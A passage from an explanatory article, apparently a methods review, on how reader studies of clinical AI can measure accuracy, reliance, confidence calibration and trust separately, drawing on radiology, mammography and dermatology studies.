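|---|---|---|---|
| AI should help | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
| Could go either way | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
| AI should harm | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

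The model predicts the direction of each effect but greatly underestimates the benefit in the top row. Inconsistency may explain part of that gap too, because Agarwal and colleagues used the unaided readings to form the groups.

#### What the estimates assume

Fitting the model requires each radiologist's probability for the same X-ray with and without AI, so the estimates come from only 68 of the 227 radiologists. Noise in the unaided probabilities is a problem here too. If a quarter of the variation in a radiologist's unaided log-odds were noise, an ordinary regression would estimate the weight on her own judgement at about 0.75 when it was really 1, and her inconsistency would be mistaken for undervaluing her own opinion.

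Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this with other radiologists' readings of the same X-ray, which reflect what is visible in the image but don't share the first radiologist's momentary slips. The correction works only if the radiologists' slips are independent. They would not be independent if, for example, an artefact on one X-ray misled several radiologists in one session but not in the next.

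The researchers also had to estimate how much the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows, so they trained a separate machine-learning model to predict the reference diagnosis from her unaided probabilities and the AI's. This assumes that her probabilities capture all the information she shares with the AI. If she and the AI both detected a faint texture that her stated probabilities didn't reflect, the estimate would count some shared evidence as new.

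The main estimates use one pair of weights for all radiologists, although estimates for individual radiologists vary. Agarwal and colleagues didn't register the procedure for choosing between the models in advance. They also tested a simpler explanation, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the AI's, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding. Under that rule, the AI could never lower a radiologist's probability, but radiologists did lower theirs when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

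## Measuring confidence and trust apart from accuracy

A radiologist who raises her suspicion of cancer from 60% to 90% after seeing the AI's output has responded to it, but she would have recalled the patient anyway. Changes like this can improve a study's main result even when every decision stays the same.

### When the AUC rises and no decision changes

Suppose the radiologist rates four patients and recalls anyone she rates at 50 or more:

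| | Tumour 1 | Tumour 2 | Healthy 1 | Healthy 2 | AUC | Patients recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 0.75 | Tumour 1 |
| With AI | 90 | 48 | 45 | 10 | 1.00 | Tumour 1 |

The AUC, the chance that a diseased patient is rated higher than a healthy one, rises because the second tumour is now rated above the healthy patient at 45. The two largest changes, from 60 to 90 and from 30 to 10, don't affect it, because those patients were already in the right order. The AUC is therefore a poor guide to how much more confident she has become.

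She still misses the second tumour. The gain affects patients' care only if somebody uses the ratings outside the study, and not just her decisions to recall patients or send them home. With a cut-off of 46, the aided ratings would catch both tumours without a false alarm, which no cut-off could do with the unaided ratings. A hospital might also use the ratings to decide which scans get a second opinion or which patients have further tests first.

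The AUC can also fall when readers find more disease. In *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, ten radiologists read the colon scans of 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, with and without computer-aided detection. The researchers picked five of the ten radiologists to illustrate the problem. The table shows how those five radiologists' results changed with the software, with changes in sensitivity and specificity given in percentage points.

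| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No gain | +4 | Up |
| 2 | +21 | −15 | Down |
| 3 | +22 | −11 | Down |
| 4 | +13 | −4 | Down |
| 5 | +21 | −8 | Up |

Reader 1 had one of the largest gains in AUC without finding any more patients with polyps.

Much of the trouble came from the ratings. The radiologists were supposed to score every suspicious spot, including those that probably weren't polyps, but a normal colon has too many of these to score. They scored little except what they believed to be polyps, and the researchers entered a zero for patients with no scored spots. Each reader's fitted ROC curve was therefore based on only 15% to 47% of the patients, and the software extrapolated the rest of the curve. For one reader's unaided scans, counting pairs of patients gave an AUC of 0.74, while two curve-fitting programs gave 0.92 and 0.95.

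A few false alarms could also change the result substantially. Reader 4 had two false alarms with the software, rated 40 and 50. When the researchers changed both ratings to 70, the fitted AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96. Giving healthy patients higher ratings can't improve how well a reader ranks patients, so the curve fitting must have produced this gain.

The researchers conclude that sensitivity and specificity are more reliable. Their conclusion is convincing for their data, though they chose these five readers because the readers showed the problem. It is less convincing when every patient gets a rating on the full scale and the analysis counts pairs instead of fitting a curve.

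The researchers also disagree with some defenders of the AUC about what counts as an improvement. The defenders would say that software which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity has only made readers more willing to call something a polyp. The researchers reply that this still affects how many patients get an accurate diagnosis, and that patients and clinicians care more about missed polyps than about false alarms. A clinic may benefit from a lower threshold for calling polyps, but it could adopt one without buying the software.

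### Asking how sure the reader is

A rating of suspicion doesn't directly measure confidence. A radiologist who puts the chance of cancer at 2% is much surer of her diagnosis than one who puts it at 50%. Asking for "confidence" without defining it doesn't measure it well either. *Exploration of Analysis Methods* cites earlier work in which radiologists explained "high confidence" in ten different ways, including that the image was good and that the finding was obvious.

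A better question is "How likely is it that your diagnosis is correct?", answered as a percentage. Researchers can explain in the instructions that a reader who says 80% should be right in about eight of ten such cases. For a yes/no diagnosis, the scale should run from 50% to 100%, because a reader who is less than 50% confident should have given the other answer. If there are more than two possible diagnoses, the scale should start at zero.

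Readers should rate their confidence in the diagnosis, not in what they would do about it. A radiologist who puts a woman's chance of cancer at 10% is 90% sure that the woman does not have it, but may still be right to recall her. The study therefore needs to record the action, the diagnosis and the confidence separately. In a sequential design, readers give all three before and after they see the AI's output.

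*Factors Associated With Professionals’ Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening* shows that short questions can measure confidence and trust separately. After each video, professionals who assess autism judged the risk as low or high, then rated their confidence in that judgement and their trust in the AI's decision, each from 1 to 7.

### Scoring calibration

The simplest score is overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Suppose AI raises a reader's accuracy from 70% to 72% and her mean confidence from 72% to 85%. Her overconfidence grows from 2 percentage points to 13. A study that reported only that accuracy and confidence had both improved would hide this increase.

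Grouping the answers by stated confidence shows where the problem lies. Here are 100 cases that would produce those averages:

| Stated confidence | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 of 35 (57%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| 75% | 32 of 45 (71%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| 95% | 18 of 20 (90%) | 46 of 60 (77%) |

Without AI, the reader rarely reported 95% confidence, and she was nearly always right when she did. With AI, she reported it three times as often and was wrong in 14 of those cases instead of two. Colleagues who had learned to rely on her when she was sure would now be misled more often.

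Measuring overconfidence within each group also reveals errors that cancel out in the overall average. A reader who is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones can have an average overconfidence of zero.

The *Brier score* combines accuracy and calibration in one number. For each answer, researchers take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. They then average the squares over all the answers. Lower scores are better, and a reader who says 50% every time scores 0.25. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.95² = 0.90 to the sum, while one given with 55% confidence adds 0.30. In the example, the score worsens from 0.198 to 0.221, even though the reader gets two more cases right.

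These scores need as much data as accuracy does. With 100 independent readings, the margin of error on an accuracy of 72% is about nine points, and the margin within each group is larger. The analysis should treat readers and cases as samples, as it does for accuracy.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) has too little data to show whether confidence rose more than accuracy. Sixteen clinicians and trainees assessed kidney or pregnancy patients with and without AI. With AI, their confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, while accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, which was not significant. But the accuracy figures cover only eight participants with five cases in each condition, so the increase was from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40. Even with more data, a five-point scale wouldn't allow the comparison, because 3.71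 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### When higher confidence is justified

A reader should become more confident when the AI's output matches her own reading, because the match is evidence that she is right. In the first phase of the prostate MRI study by Chen and colleagues, the radiologists' initial readings, made before they saw the AI's output, were right 63% of the time. These initial readings were right in 73% of the cases where the AI's output matched them and in 40% of the cases where it didn't.

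A radiologist who started out 63% sure of every diagnosis should therefore have become about 73% sure of her own answer when the AI agreed, and only 40% sure when it disagreed. Over all the cases, these changes cancel out. A reader who gains confidence when the AI agrees but loses none when it disagrees will become overconfident, even with a good AI.

To find this pattern, researchers can split changes in confidence by whether the AI agreed with the reader's initial decision and whether it was right. This table is for yes/no diagnoses:

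| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreed with the reader | Both were right, so higher confidence is deserved | Both were wrong, and higher confidence makes the mistake harder to catch |
| AI disagreed with the reader | The reader should switch, or at least become less sure | The reader should keep her answer, and may order needless tests if she becomes less sure |

The most dangerous result is higher confidence in a wrong answer. This can happen when a reader switches to wrong advice, but Chen and colleagues' radiologists did that in only one case out of 75 on average. In an average of 14 cases, they made the same mistake as the AI, so its advice could make them more confident without changing their diagnosis. Measures of reliance that count changed decisions don't capture this harm. A radiologist who has become sure that a patient has no cancer may cancel a follow-up scan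 that would have found it.

Some of this harm is unavoidable, because when the AI agrees with a reader, she can't tell whether they are both right or both wrong. The fair test is whether her confidence matches her accuracy across all the cases where they agree.

The mammography study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* shows that confidence can change with little change in accuracy. Ten residents gave 2,230 readings, then reassessed them four weeks later with the AI's output and their own earlier answers in view. They changed the diagnostic category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. Exact agreement with two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

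In 325 readings, the residents changed their confidence but kept their initial category. For 271 of these, the reason they chose was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. That is odd given that they had kept their category, but they had only three options, and none was that the AI had agreed with them.

The study didn't control for the effect of a second look. The researchers also didn't split the confidence changes by whether the answer was right, so the study doesn't show how much of the new confidence was misplaced.

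Confidence may also depend on what the AI reports. In the survey *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of 56 clinicians said that software for finding fractures made them more confident when it detected one, but only 32 said it made them more confident in ruling one out. Researchers should therefore report confidence separately for positive and negative AI outputs, since an average could hide a large effect of one.

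### Accuracy and confidence in six settings

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined six studies involving more than 300 medical professionals. Two were the knee MRI and spinal X-ray studies described earlier, one was of heart recordings, and three were of endoscopy. All six used a sequential design, and participants rated their confidence in both decisions from 1 to 6.

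Pooled accuracy rose by 3.5 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the abstract gives a gain of two points. Confidence, pooled over five of the studies, rose by 2.8 points (interval 2.0 to 3.6) on a scale converted to 0–100, which is about a seventh of one step on the original scale.

Similar gains in accuracy and confidence do not establish good calibration, because confidence ratings such as 5 out of 6 or 3.71 out of 5 are not probabilities. A larger gain in accuracy also did not always come with a larger gain in confidence. The spinal X-ray study had the largest rise in accuracy, 9.4 points, and the smallest rise in confidence, 0.7 points.

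Cabitza and colleagues treat higher confidence as a sign that users are satisfied. A rise in confidence is desirable only if it occurred mainly on correct answers, and the pooled results don't show whether it did. Some of their confidence intervals also seem too narrow. For the seven orthopaedists who each read 12 spinal X-rays, the interval for the appropriate reliance score is 0.33 to 0.45. It should be about 0.29 to 0.49 even if their 84 decisions were independent.

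### Asking about trust

Researchers commonly define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something because of positive expectations about its behavior, according to *From resistance to reliance*, a study of radiologists. Trust is an attitude, so it needn't match what a reader does on a given case. A radiologist may overrule an AI she trusts when she finds a scan easy, or follow one she distrusts when she can't make sense of the scan.

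Some studies use another measure as a proxy for trust. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes one that used confidence. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) used rankings of reliance, and counted an AI's output as trusted if a physician ranked it first and not trusted if the physician ranked it second or third. A ranking is only relative, so a physician can rank an output first without trusting it much.

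#### Choosing a questionnaire

The most common trust questionnaire is the one Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 to 7. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested it across a range of AI applications and found it valid and reliable. They also tested a short form, since 12 statements are often too many to rate repeatedly.

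*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) reports a validation study in which 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Their answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than the single scale proposed by the questionnaire's creators. Many researchers still combine the two. In the study of kidney and pregnancy patients, the researchers reversed the scores for the five negative statements and averaged all 12, which gave a trust score of 5.18. With that method, a clinician who agrees completely with every statement, positive and negative, scores 4.5, while one with no opinion on any of them scores 4. Reporting trust and distrust separately would show how much their answers differ.

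Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) present a newer questionnaire specific to health advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. They designed it for the public, so researchers should test it on clinicians before relying on it in a reader study.

#### When to ask

Readers can answer questions about their general attitude to AI before the study starts. The full questionnaire about the AI being tested makes sense only after they have used it, for example at the end of each aided phase. A single question after each final decision is more practical for tracking trust from case to case.

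Asking about trust may change how readers use the AI. A radiologist who has to rate its advice after every case will probably look harder for its mistakes. If she rates the advice before giving her diagnosis, she may also feel she should reject advice she has just rated poor, to be consistent. Readers should therefore enter their diagnosis first, on a separate screen that they can't return to.

For this reason, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) placed the choice to accept or reject advice above the trust questions. But participants saw all the questions on one screen and submitted them together, so they could have read the trust questions first or gone back to change their choice.

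Researchers can test whether asking about trust changes readers' behavior by randomly assigning half of them to answer a trust question after each case and the other half to answer it only at the end. If the first group follows wrong advice less often, the question itself may be the reason. A study with eight readers is too small for this comparison, so asking everyone at the end of a phase is safer.

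### Where trust and reliance diverged

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of a study in which clinicians' opinions differed from their behaviour. In it, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. People wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

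The radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower out of seven when they thought an AI had written it. Wrong advice sharply reduced their diagnostic accuracy under either label, and the label made no significant difference to how much the advice influenced them, though a modest one remains possible. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect the radiologists' real attitudes.

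The ratings averaged four questions, including how much the physician agreed with the findings and how useful they were, so they measured more than trust. Physicians also rated the advice before giving their diagnosis. If rating first made their diagnoses more consistent with their ratings, it should have narrowed the gap between opinion and behaviour, so it can't easily explain that gap.

A 2024 study by another team used the same eight cases with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to compare two ways of explaining a simulated AI's advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the boxes and 85.3% with the comparison images. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to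 chance. Physicians' confidence and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect on their diagnoses.

The team also calculated "simple trust", which measured how quickly a physician's answer moved towards or away from the AI's. It was higher with the boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Despite its name, simple trust measures behaviour, so a physician who sees at once that the AI is right can score as high as one who accepts its answer without checking.

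Stated trust can fall while an AI is helping. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that health workers reported trusting a system less when it displayed its performance figures (average rating 4.65) or the contribution of each symptom (4.62) than when it showed the Centor score, an established checklist (4.95). Familiarity with the checklist could explain some of the difference. A developer aiming for the highest trust rating might have removed information that clinicians need to judge the advice.

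Choudhury and colleagues found that people may accept advice they trust less. In their study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 written cases, 11 of which came with wrong AI advice. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in wrong advice 0.77 points lower than in right advice, but they still accepted wrong advice half the time, compared with 84% for right advice.

Participants trusted right advice more than wrong advice and followed it more often, but neither difference was large enough to prevent many mistakes. They could only accept or reject the advice, so someone with doubts may still have accepted it because they thought it more likely right than wrong. One of the three trust questions was about how likely the participant was to act on the advice. This overlaps with reliance and probably makes trust and reliance look more closely related than they are.

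#### Judging the evidence behind an answer

A clinician's opinion of a particular AI answer can predict reliance much better than their general attitude to AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

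Their judgement of the sources went closely with whether they followed the model:

| At least one source seemed to support the model's answer | Accepted a correction | Dropped a right answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When a source seemed to support the model, the physicians gained 93 right answers and lost 15, so relying on the sources was sensible on average. Chanda and colleagues describe the 15 lost answers as a safety risk. The physicians lacked a way to recognise wrong answers that came with convincing sources.

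The sources may not have caused all of this difference. Physicians who were already persuaded by the model's answer might have been more willing to say that a source supported it, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. Physicians probably also read the sources more carefully than they would at work, because they had to rate each one.

### Reading the four measures together

The table below lists possible interpretations of some common combinations of results. Most combinations have more than one, so the last column gives something to check.

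| Accuracy | Reliance | Confidence | Trust | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Readers accept many corrections and little wrong advice | Up about as much as accuracy | Up | The AI helps, and readers have noticed | Whether they would still catch its mistakes if those were rarer |
| Up | Readers accept many corrections and little wrong advice | Unchanged | Down | Readers use good advice but remember the AI's mistakes | Trust and distrust scores separately |
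| Unchanged | Few decisions change | Up | Unchanged or up | The AI reassures readers without changing their diagnoses | Confidence in mistakes that readers share with the AI |
| Unchanged | Many decisions change, for better and worse | Up | Up or down | Gains and losses cancel out | Results for right and wrong advice separately |
| Unchanged | Few decisions change | Unchanged | High | Readers like the AI but seldom use it, or seldom disagree with it | How many corrections they rejected |
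| Down | Readers often follow wrong advice | Up | Up | Readers over-rely on the AI without realising it | Which of the AI's errors persuade them, and why |
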